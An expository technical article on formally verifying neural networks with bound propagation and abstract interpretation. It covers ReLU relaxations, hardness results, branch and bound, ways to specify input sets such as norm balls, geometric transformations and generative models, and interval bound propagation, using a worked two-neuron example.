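# Bound Propagation and Abstract Interpretation for Neural Network Verification

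## What an over-approximation proves

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Bound propagation is a fast way to do this. It passes the whole set through the network at once, computing for each layer a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every value the layer could produce. The shape is called an over-approximation because it usually contains other values too. If every value in the final shape meets the condition, the network's real outputs for those inputs do too. The theory behind this step, abstract interpretation, comes from the analysis of ordinary computer programs and predates its use on neural networks by decades.

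### The verification problem

A feedforward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector, and applies an activation function to the result. Much of the theory concerns the rectified linear unit activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The input z is called the neuron's pre-activation. A ReLU neuron is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise.

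A verification problem consists of a network f, an input set X and an output property. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls the input set the precondition and the output property the postcondition. Whenever x satisfies the precondition, f(x) must satisfy the postcondition. For an image classifier, X might be every image whose pixels all lie within some distance ε of those of one photograph, and the property might be that the predicted class stays the same. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and proved, among other things, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) adds fairness (a loan decision that does not change with the applicant's gender) and equivalence (a small network that picks the same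 class as the large one it is meant to replace).

Many of these properties come down to the sign of one number. Let f_c(x) be the score of the correct class and f_k(x) the score of a rival class. Their difference is the margin, and the quantity of interest is its minimum over the input set:

m = min over x in X of ( f_c(x) − f_k(x) )

If m is positive for every rival, no input in X changes the prediction. A verifier can prove that m is positive without computing it exactly, by finding a positive number L that is provably no larger than m. Bound propagation is meant to produce such an L.

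In practice, verification tools also have a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition, in which each instance consists of a network, a property and a timeout. A tool can report that the property holds, report that it is violated, or return "unknown". A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

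### Why not test, or compute the answer exactly?

Testing evaluates the network at finitely many points, and X usually contains infinitely many. Even if each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit could take only three values, there would be 3^784 images to try, a number with 375 digits. A tester also cannot assume that the network behaves smoothly between the points tried. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph in which altering a single pixel changed the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

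ReLU networks can be verified exactly by checking each pattern of on and off neurons separately. On the part of the input set where a given pattern occurs, the network is a linear function. If linear constraints describe the inputs and the property, checking a pattern is a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. But n neurons can have up to 2^n patterns. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLU neurons, so it could have up to about 2 × 10^90. Many patterns never occur, but Katz and colleagues report that with the naive encoding, which hands these cases to a solver, the number of cases does become unmanageable in practice, so the encoding works only for very small networks.

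No clever algorithm is likely to remove the difficulty in general, because the problem is NP-hard: a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in the class NP. Bollig gives a short proof that turns a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "A or B or C". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then the expression

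1 − ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. (For a negated variable, use 1 − r in place of r.) Adding up one such expression per clause counts the satisfied clauses. Network inputs are real numbers, so something must force them to be 0 or 1, and ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5 does this, since it is zero only at those two values. Now ask whether any input makes all of these second expressions zero while the count reaches the full number of clauses. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

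Deciding whether a violating input exists is also in NP. *Reluplex* had already stated that the problem is NP-complete, but the argument for membership had a gap. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) closes it by guessing the on/off pattern and then solving the linear program. Proving that no violating input exists is coNP-complete.

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) shows that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for every input set that contains a ball, however small. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. Bound propagation runs in polynomial time, so unless P = NP,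 no version of it can guarantee a bound within a fixed factor, such as ten, of the true maximum on every network. These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

### Abstract interpretation

People who verify ordinary software faced a similar limit much earlier, since no tool can decide correctness for every program. One response was abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 as a general theory of approximating what programs do. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes Astrée, an analyzer based on this theory that checks aircraft software of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

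Applied to a network with layers f₁, …, f_N, the method has three steps.

1. Choose an abstract domain, meaning a family of shapes such as boxes, and pick a shape A₀ from it that contains the input set X.
2. At each layer i, apply an abstract transformer: a rule that turns the shape A_{i−1} into a new shape A_i.
3. Check whether every point of the final shape A_N satisfies the output property.

The only requirement on the transformer is that A_i must contain the layer's true output f_i(v) for every point v in A_{i−1}. A_i may also contain points that no input produces.

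That is enough to make the whole procedure sound, meaning that it never certifies a false statement. Any x in X lies in A₀. The first transformer's obligation guarantees that f₁(x) lies in A₁, the second's guarantees that f₂(f₁(x)) lies in A₂, and so on until f(x) lies in A_N. If every point of A_N satisfies the property, then f(x) does. Since x was arbitrary, the property holds on all of X. The argument relies only on each transformer's own obligation, so a tool builder can prove each transformer correct separately and then combine them freely.

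*TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) goes further by checking bounds of this kind in Lean, a system in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. It also warns that most verification methods assume exact real arithmetic, while a deployed network rounds its numbers, so a guarantee about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one.

If some point of A_N violates the property, the property may still be true. An input may produce that point, in which case the property is false, or a transformer may have added it and no input produces it. The shape alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the result is "unknown". The method is therefore incomplete, meaning that it may fail to certify a true statement. A failed certificate is no evidence of a flaw in the network, because the cause may be a shape that fits badly or slack that built up over many layers.

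### The triangle around one ReLU

Some abstract domains represent the linear part of a layer exactly, but the activation function is harder to handle. Suppose earlier steps have shown that a neuron's pre-activation z satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u, and let h = ReLU(z) be its output. If l ≥ 0 then h = z, and if u ≤ 0 then h = 0, so neither case needs approximation. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable, and the graph of h against z bends at z = 0.

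A relaxation replaces this exact relation with a larger set that is easier to optimize over. Two of its edges come straight from the definition of the maximum: h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. The upper edge comes from convexity. Any z between l and u is a weighted average of the two endpoints, with weight t = (z − l)/(u − l) on u and 1 − t on l. A convex function never exceeds the same weighted average of its endpoint values, which are 0 at l and u at u. So h ≤ (1 − t)·0 + t·u, and the three constraints together are

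h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The three linear constraints enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). All three corners lie on the graph of the ReLU, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the triangle. The triangle is therefore the tightest convex enclosure of a single neuron for given l and u, although treating several neurons jointly can rule out more. Its area is −lu/2, which shrinks as the pre-activation bounds tighten. Methods that can use only one lower line per neuron replace the two lower edges with h ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1.

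### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to compare methods by the numbers they return:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ both in [−1, 1]

Its first layer matches that of a larger example by Kwiatkowska and Zhang. The pre-activations are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each ranges over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. The upper edge of each triangle gives the bound h ≤ z/2 + 1, which at z = 0 allows an output of 1 where the true value is 0.

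We can find the exact range by checking four cases. If both neurons are off, y = 0. If only the first is on, y = x₁ + x₂, and if only the second is on, y = x₁ − x₂; neither can exceed 2 on this input set. If both are on, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is also at most 2. A sum of two ReLUs is never negative, so y lies between 0 and 2. Moving x₁ from 0 to 1 with x₂ = 0 produces every value in that interval, so the exact range is [0, 2].

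The properties y < 3.5 and y < 2.5 are both true, but the second allows much less slack in the upper bound. A method that returns the enclosure [0, 3] proves y < 3.5 but must answer "unknown" on y < 2.5.

### Attacks and branch and bound

Evaluating the network at any single input gives a lower bound on its maximum output, and an attack searches for inputs that make this bound as large as possible. One common attack, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient towards a violation and moves the candidate back into the input set after each step. On the example network, a search that starts at (0.5, 0.2) begins with both neurons on and y = 1, and the gradient points towards larger x₁. The search moves to x₁ = 1 and finds y = 2. Together with a certified upper bound of 3, this places the true maximum in [2, 3]. The input it found is also a counterexample to any property that requires y <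 1.9.

However, a failed attack proves nothing. If the same search starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off, so the gradient is zero and the search stays at y = 0.

The same bracketing works for a whole test set. Suppose a classifier gets all 100 test images right, a verifier certifies 60 of them, and an attack finds counterexamples for 30 others. The verified accuracy is 60%, and the true share of images on which the network is both right and robust is between 60% and 70%.

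Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, though rounding complicates the check. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition tightened its rules so that a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it satisfies the original specification exactly when run in a fixed software environment. If the input is valid but its output meets the violation condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands.

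When the attack finds nothing and the bound is too loose, the usual next step is branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each one, drops those that are proved, and splits the rest again. To prove y < 2.5 on the example network, we can split on the sign of z₁.

- If z₁ ≤ 0, the first neuron is off and y = ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2. This case is proved.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, the first neuron contributes exactly z₁. Using the triangle's upper edge for the second neuron gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which reaches 3 at (1, 1), so this case needs another split. With z₂ ≤ 0, y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2. With z₂ ≥ 0, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

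The search proves the property with three final cases, whereas listing every on/off pattern would take four. The saving is trivial here, but on real networks it determines whether the search finishes. For ReLU networks, splitting on neurons makes the search complete in principle, because a linear program gives the exact answer once every neuron's state is fixed.

A verifier can also split the input set instead of the neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong et al., 2026) describes this version for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. The tool first runs an attack, then tries one pass of bound propagation over the whole input set, and only then starts splitting, bounding tens of thousands of pieces at once on a GPU. It still uses bound propagation on each piece, so tighter bounds verify more pieces per round and faster ones allow more rounds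 before the timeout. If any piece is still unverified at the timeout and the tool has found no counterexample, it returns "unknown".

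## Describing the inputs a proof must cover

A certificate covers only the inputs in the set X, so the first step in a proof is to choose X. A set that is too small leaves out inputs that the network will receive in use. If the set is too large, it may contain images that belong to another class, in which case the property is false and no proof exists.

### Balls around one input

Most published results use a ball, meaning all inputs x′ within a distance ε of a given input x. The two usual distances are the maximum change to any coordinate (ℓ∞) and the Euclidean distance (ℓ2):

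‖x′ − x‖∞ = max_i |x′_i − x_i|,  ‖x′ − x‖₂ = √( Σ_i (x′_i − x_i)² )

An ℓ∞ ball is a box in which each pixel can change by up to ε, independently of the others. In a Euclidean ball, how much one pixel can change depends on how much the others change. One pixel can change by ε if the rest stay fixed, but if all 784 pixels of a 28 × 28 image change equally, each can change by only ε/28. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius as the largest ε for which the predicted class stays the same throughout the ball. A certificate gives a lower bound on this radius, and an adversarial example gives an upper bound.

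Both balls are convenient because a linear function c·x′ has a simple minimum over them:

ℓ∞: c·x − ε Σ_i |c_i|  ℓ2: c·x − ε √( Σ_i c_i² )

The worst input moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight in the ℓ∞ case, and moves the whole image by ε in the direction of −c in the Euclidean case, where c is the vector of weights. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which also allows a different radius for each pixel.

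A verifier that works with boxes can enclose a Euclidean ball in one, but the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of inputs. For 784 pixels the factor is 28. This loosens the bound even on the two-neuron example network, whose input set, [−1, 1]², is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1. Suppose we need a bound only on the Euclidean disc of radius 1. Both pre-activations then lie in [−√2, √2], so the upper edge of each triangle is h ≤ (z + √2)/2. Adding the two edges gives y ≤ x₁ + √2, which is at most 2.42 on the disc and proves y < 2.5. If we enclose the disc in the box first, the upper edges give only y ≤ 3. The true maximum is 2 on both sets. A later section covers methods that keep the Euclidean shape in deeper layers.

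Pixel values also have limits, usually 0 and 1. If a pixel is 0.02 and ε is 0.05, the ball allows −0.03, which no image contains. Clipping an ℓ∞ ball to the valid range shortens some of its intervals. A Euclidean ball is no longer a ball after clipping, so the formula above still gives a valid lower bound, but it may not be exact. Ignoring the limits is sound, but it can make a true property unprovable and lead to "counterexamples" that are not images. Many networks rescale their pixels first, in which case ε and the limits need the same rescaling.

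A small ℓ∞ ball leaves out images with a sticker or a dead pixel, because these change a few pixels by a large amount. A small Euclidean ball leaves out modest changes to the whole image. For example, brightening all 784 pixels by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.4. Neither ball is good at covering motion. If a white line one pixel wide on a black background moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ ball that includes the moved line needs ε = 1, and after clipping, that ball contains every possible image.

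### When a few parameters move every pixel

A rotation changes most of the pixels in an image, but it has only one parameter, the angle. To find the value at position (i, j) of the rotated image, measured from the centre, we trace the position back to the original:

(i cos θ + j sin θ, −i sin θ + j cos θ)

For scaling by λ we divide both coordinates by λ, and for a shear by m we subtract m·j from i. The traced position usually falls between pixels, so an interpolation rule supplies the value. The common choice, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, weighting nearer ones more. The rule helps define the input set, so a proof for bilinear interpolation does not cover software that interpolates differently.

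Brightness and contrast adjustments change each pixel value p to αp + β. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. If a parameter t blends the image with one fixed blurred copy, each pixel value is exactly linear in t, but it depends nonlinearly on the width of the blur. Camera motion is harder to describe because near objects shift further than distant ones and the camera can uncover surfaces that the original image does not show. A formula for it therefore needs depth information or a model of the scene.

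The simplest enclosure records only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so it loses how the pixels vary together. For example, if two pixels change by p₁ = t and p₂ = −t, with t in [0, 1], their sum is always 0, but the box formed by their intervals, [0, 1] and [−1, 0], allows any sum from −1 to 1. If we keep p₁ and p₂ as functions of t, the sum is t − t = 0. Real transformations give curves, so the task is to bound each curve above and below by a linear function of the parameters.

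### Fitting the lines and making them sound

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, do this with DeepG. Earlier methods bounded the sine, the cosine, each product and the interpolation separately, and lost precision at every step. DeepG treats the whole transformation as one function from parameters to pixel value. Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians. DeepG computes the lower line in four steps.

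1. Sample. At angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Fit. A linear program finds the line that stays at or below every sample with the smallest average gap. Here it is 1.07 − 0.9φ. The line may still cross the curve between samples.
3. Bound the error. Let e(φ) be the height of the line above the curve. If the slope of e never exceeds L in size, then on an interval of width w, e is at most its value at the centre plus Lw/2. The algorithm repeatedly splits the interval with the highest such bound, and stops when that bound is within a chosen tolerance of the largest error it has found. With a tolerance of 0.02, the error is at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10.
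4. Shift. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.9φ, which lies below the curve at every angle in the range.

The same procedure with the direction of the bounds reversed gives the upper line. Soundness depends only on step 3, where interval arithmetic on the derivative gives a valid L, so poor samples can make the lines loose but never wrong. Bilinear interpolation has kinks where the traced position crosses from one group of four pixels to the next, but these don't affect soundness because the argument needs only a limit on the slope.

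A verifier then carries these lines through the network, as a later section describes. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that Balunović and colleagues certified with separate pixel intervals and with DeepG's lines, using the same verifier for both. The datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The networks are convolutional, with 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 45,216 for CIFAR-10.

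| Transformation | Dataset | Intervals | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | MNIST | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| Translation ±2 pixels in each direction | MNIST | 0% | 77.0% |
| Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | MNIST | 0% | 34.0% |
| Scaling ±20% | Fashion-MNIST | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Rotation ±10° | CIFAR-10 | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| Rotation ±2°, shear ±2% | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 54.2% |

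Much of DeepG's gain comes from bounding the transformation as a whole. For translations of up to a quarter of a pixel, DeepG certified 90% of images, while linear bounds on each separate operation certified 14%. The share certified also depends on how the network was trained. On the two-pixel translation task, DeepG certified 12% of images for a normally trained MNIST network and 77% for one trained on shifted and adversarially perturbed images.

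### Splitting the parameter range

All these results depend on cutting the parameter range into pieces and proving each piece separately. The bounds fit a short piece of curve better because it is closer to a straight line. Splitting can also be necessary however tight the bounds are. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) proves that when one pass of a linear-bound verifier certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them. The average of a bar tilted 45° left and the same bar tilted 45° right is a cross. If the network classifies the cross differently from the bars, no single pass can certify the whole range.

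The number of proofs grows quickly with the number of parameters. Splitting each of four parameters into ten pieces requires 10,000 proofs, so fast bounds are valuable. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds DeepG for graphics processors as Super-DeepG. The paper shows that the best line must touch at least one sample, so for one parameter the program can try every sample as a contact point and skip the linear-program solver. Super-DeepG also replaces the repeated splitting in step 3 with a uniform grid, which lets it process all pixels in parallel.

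Super-DeepG certified 98 of 100 MNIST test images for rotations of ±30°, split into one-degree pieces. These were all the images that the network classified correctly. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG, but DeepG ran on an ordinary processor, so some of the speedup is due to hardware. With six-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 86 images. For CIFAR-10 rotations of ±10°, it certified 65 of 100 images, 74 of which the network classified correctly.

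More elaborate bounds can make up for wider pieces, but they take longer to compute. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses bent lines instead of straight ones. According to Cohen and colleagues, that method certifies 91 of the 100 MNIST images with six-degree pieces but takes 28.3 seconds per image, so straight lines on smaller pieces certify more images in less time. Splitting does not make every enclosure tight enough, however. Cohen and colleagues also ran FGV, a very fast verifier that uses intervals. On the CIFAR-10 network it certified no more than 23 images, even with pieces of two millionths of a degree and 443 seconds per image. But on MNIST networks trained specifically for FGV, it certifies 94% of images in 0.002 seconds each.

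Larger images are still difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of ±5°. The network had no geometric training and classified 59 of the 100 correctly.

### Adding the transformation to the network

Another option is to write the transformation as extra layers in front of the network. The combined network takes the parameters as its input, and an ordinary verifier can handle it. Mohapatra and colleagues call their version Semantify-NN. Brightness and contrast need only one ReLU layer. With v = (1 + ε_c)x + ε_b, where ε_c changes the contrast and ε_b the brightness, the pixel clipped to [0, 1] is

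ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1)

Changes in hue, saturation and lightness can also be written as short sums of ReLUs of the parameter. On a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, converting hue changes to a box of pixel values certified an average shift of about 0.4° around the colour wheel. Encoding the hue change as an extra layer raised the average to 24°, and splitting the hue range raised it to 108°. A grid search found misclassifications at an average of 118°, which left little room for improvement.

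Rotation suits this approach less well, because each original pixel affects a given output pixel only over a narrow range of angles, and straight lines fit such a spike badly. Useful results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 required splitting the range of angles into around 40,000 pieces. Semantify-NN reduces the computation by finding pre-activation intervals for each piece, merging those intervals, and building one set of linear bounds that all the pieces share. With 100 pieces in every half degree, it certified an average of 43.3° on a convolutional MNIST network, where the attack succeeded at 48.0°. The gap was much wider on the CIFAR-10 network, where it certified 10.7° and the attack succeeded at 30.8°.

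The grid search tests only finitely many angles, so it proves nothing about the angles in between. There are only finitely many whole-pixel shifts, however, so a program can try them all. This took Mohapatra and colleagues less than two seconds per image.

### Letting each pixel move separately

Rotation and scaling follow fixed formulas, which cannot describe a warped or wobbling image. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) gives each pixel its own displacement vector. The parameter δ limits how far a pixel can move. A second parameter, γ, limits how much neighbouring vectors can differ, and it is 0 for a translation because every pixel moves by the same vector.

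A box of pixel values is exact for a greyscale image whose pixels move independently, but under a smoothness limit it also includes images that no smooth warp produces. To account for the limit, a verifier can bound each pixel's value by planes in its displacement and add the smoothness limits as constraints in a linear program. In the paper's small example, the margin is at least 0.25 + 0.5w − 0.25v, where v and w are the horizontal displacements of two neighbouring pixels and both lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. If v and w vary independently, the minimum of this bound is −0.125 and the proof fails. Limiting their difference to at most 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.0625, so the proof succeeds.

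On a small MNIST network with δ = 0.4 pixels, a smoothness limit of 0.001 raised the share of images certified from 6% to 77%, but for a much narrower set of warps. The displacements are also tiny. A 30° rotation moves a pixel that is ten pixels from the centre by about five pixels, so Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialized methods for rotations. *DeformRS* (2021) has the same trade-off with randomized smoothing, which gives probabilistic guarantees. It certified 90% of MNIST images for displacement fields with a total Euclidean size of 2, but a field that moves all 784 pixels by two pixels each has a total size of 56.

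### Sets that a generative model defines

Nobody has a formula for fog or for a head turning. A generative network can stand in for one by turning a short vector z, the latent code, into an image. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator g on pairs of clean and altered images, and define the input set as

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }

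They built such sets for blur, weather and digital corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for changes in room lighting. Placing g in front of the classifier reduces the problem to a Euclidean ball again. Chiu and colleagues give this as one reason to want better bounds for such balls.

The generator makes verification much harder because it maps a simple latent set to a complicated set of images. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) consider the latent codes on a straight segment between a photograph of a face and its mirror image, which decode to the head at intermediate angles. Any convex enclosure of these images also contains the pixel average of the two end images, a meaningless double exposure. Their method tracks the segment itself through the network. Each ReLU layer cuts it where a neuron switches on or off, leaving a chain of shorter segments.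 When the chain grows too long, the method replaces groups of short segments with boxes. It scales to nearly 100,000 neurons. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) also certifies along latent segments, after retraining the generator so that different latent directions change different features of the image.

A certificate over a learned set covers the images that the generator can produce, which may not include a real foggy photograph. Wong and Kolter report an average distance of 0.005 from real altured images to the nearest member of the set on the CIFAR-10 corruptions. If this is a mean squared error per pixel, a typical pixel is off by about 0.07, or 18 of 255 brightness levels, and a difference that size could change the classifier's output. The figure is also an average over test images with these same kinds of corruption, so it doesn't bound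 the worst case or the error for weather missing from the data. Adding a small ball around every generated image would cover real images whose error is below its radius, but it would also enlarge the set to certify.

A generator can also make the opposite error by producing an image that no longer shows the original object, so someone has to look at a counterexample from a learned set before concluding that the classifier is wrong.

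## Pushing intervals through a network

The simplest way to carry an input set through a network is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one interval per neuron after every layer and does not track how the neurons vary together. Of the bounds in common use, IBP's take the least computation and are usually the loosest.

### The procedure

A box has a centre vector c and a radius vector r, and the value of neuron i lies between c_i − r_i and c_i + r_i. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives one rule for each type of layer.

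1. An affine layer Wx + b maps the centre to Wc + b and the radius to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W.
2. An increasing activation σ, such as ReLU or the sigmoid, maps the endpoints: the new interval runs from σ(c − r) to σ(c + r). Half the sum of the new endpoints is the next centre, and half their difference is the next radius.

For each row of W, the first rule applies the previous section's formula for a linear function over a box, so each output's interval is exact for the layer's input box. The same rule covers convolutions because they are affine.

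Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, write the affine rule in terms of endpoints instead. To get an output's lower end, they multiply each positive weight by its input's lower end and each negative weight by its input's upper end. The result is the same, but this form takes four matrix multiplications. The centre and radius form takes two, so IBP needs about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes. Software usually rounds lower ends down and upper ends up so that the interval always contains the exact result, as Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*.

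Ramon Moore's 1966 book *Interval Analysis* made interval arithmetic a standard tool for bounding rounding and measurement errors in numerical work, long before it was applied to neural networks. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) treated the robustness of neural networks as a problem in abstract interpretation, with abstract transformers for fully connected and convolutional layers. *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) used such transformers during training to produce networks that are easier to certify. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues found that plain intervals, with a careful training schedule, beat tighter and slower relaxations on most of their benchmarks. On one of their MNIST networks, with ε = 0.3, interval bounds left 8.21% of test images misclassified or uncertified, while an exact solver with a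 ten-minute limit per image left 8.05%. Interval bounds are typically this close only on networks trained to make them tight, which a later section discusses.

### The dependency problem

The input box of the two-neuron example network has centre (0, 0) and radius (1, 1). Every first-layer weight is 1 or −1, so both pre-activations have centre 0 and radius 2. ReLU maps the endpoints −2 and 2 to 0 and 2, so each hidden neuron lies in [0, 2]. Adding the two intervals bounds y by [0, 4]. The true range is [0, 2], so y < 3.5 and y < 2.5 both hold, but IBP cannot prove either.

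Every interval before the final addition is exact. The first hidden neuron reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), and the second only at (1, −1), so no input brings both to 2. The sum |z₁| + |z₂| equals twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it never exceeds 2, and the reachable pairs (h₁, h₂) fill only the triangle where h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. IBP allows every pair in the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], and its bound of 4 comes from the unreachable corner (2, 2).

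This is called the dependency problem. Interval arithmetic treats two quantities as independent even when they share inputs, just as a box of pixel values does not capture how the pixels vary together.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for the loss in networks without activation functions. For two layers W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius ε in every coordinate,

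exact radius: |W₂W₁| ε  IBP radius: |W₂| |W₁| ε

where ε stands for a vector with every entry equal to ε. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. IBP takes absolute values first, and nothing cancels. If we remove the ReLUs from the example network, y = 2x₁ and W₂W₁ = (2, 0), so the exact radius is 2. But |W₂||W₁| = (2, 2), which gives 4.

The two radii agree on every box only when, for each input and output, the weight products along all paths between them have the same sign. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, but they can represent far fewer functions. At random initialization, the gap between the radii grows with the network's width and depth. Mao and colleagues give an example of a small ReLU classifier in which the rival class trails by at least 0.3 everywhere in the input box. IBP can only show that the rival leads by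 at most 0.6, so it fails to certify the network even though it is robust.

Smaller boxes lose less precision. If we split the example's range for x₂ into pieces of width w, the upper bounds of the two hidden neurons add up to 2 + w on each piece. Two pieces give y ≤ 3, which proves y < 3.5, and five pieces give y ≤ 2.4, which proves y < 2.5. Splitting x₂ helps because it has opposite signs in the two neurons. Splitting x₁ instead doesn't help, because the piece nearest x₁ = 1 still gives a bound of 4. Splitting every input is infeasible for an image, since halving the range of each of 784 pixels produces 2^784 boxes.

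When the input set is a Euclidean ball, Lyu and colleagues use the exact formula for the ball to bound the first layer, rather than enclosing the ball in a box. On the unit disc, the example's pre-activations lie in [−√2, √2], and IBP then gives y ≤ 2√2 ≈ 2.83. This proves y < 3.5 on the disc, which IBP on the enclosing box cannot prove because it again gives a bound of 4.

### Folding the margin into the last layer

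A classifier's scores share all the neurons of the last hidden layer, so bounding two scores separately and subtracting the results runs into the dependency problem again. Suppose we attach two scores to the example's hidden neurons:

f_c = h₁ + h₂ + 1,  f_k = h₁

IBP puts f_c in [1, 5] and f_k in [0, 2]. Subtracting the intervals shows only that the margin is at least 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to certify the prediction. If we subtract the formulas first, h₁ cancels and the margin is h₂ + 1. This is at least 1, so the prediction is certified.

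In general, the margin is an affine function of the last hidden layer with weights w_c − w_k, where w_c and w_k are the rows of the last weight matrix for the two classes. Bounding the margin directly gives a radius of Σ_j |w_cj − w_kj| r_j, while bounding the two class outputs separately gives Σ_j (|w_cj| + |w_kj|) r_j, which is never smaller. The weights are subtracted once per pair of classes, before any input arrives, so the improvement adds almost no computation. In training experiments by Gowal and colleagues, it gave a small but consistent gain in verified accuracy, mostly for smaller networks. The same method can merge any affine maps that follow one another directly, but not maps separated by a ReLU. It therefore can't tighten the example's bound on y, where the cancellation has to cross the ReLU layer.

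### What intervals can do in principle

IBP bounds the formula that a network evaluates, and two networks can compute the same function by different formulas. Take a ramp that falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1 and is flat elsewhere. Two ways to write it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)  and  ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On the interval [0, 2], IBP returns [−1, 2] for the first network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the second, in which x appears only once. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) use a similar pair of networks to ask whether every function has a network that intervals can analyse well.

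They prove that the answer is yes, up to any positive error. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B in the set, IBP returns an interval [L, U] that satisfies

|L − min f(B)| ≤ δ  and  |U − max f(B)| ≤ δ

where min f(B) and max f(B) are the extremes of f on B. (This reading assumes that the range of f on B is wider than 2δ; for narrower ranges the theorem still guarantees that the returned interval extends at most δ beyond it.) Ordinary universal approximation, the classical result that networks can approximate any continuous function, is the special case in which each box is a single point.

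The proof cuts f horizontally into slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each.

- A clipping step, 1 − ReLU(1 − v), stops the output of each small network at the top of its slice. However loose the intervals inside it are, the slice contributes an error of at most δ/2.
- On a given box, slices well below the minimum of f come out completely full and slices well above its maximum completely empty, with no error. Slices well inside the range really do vary from empty to full.
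- That leaves at most two slices near each end of the range that can be wrong, for a total error of at most δ at each end.

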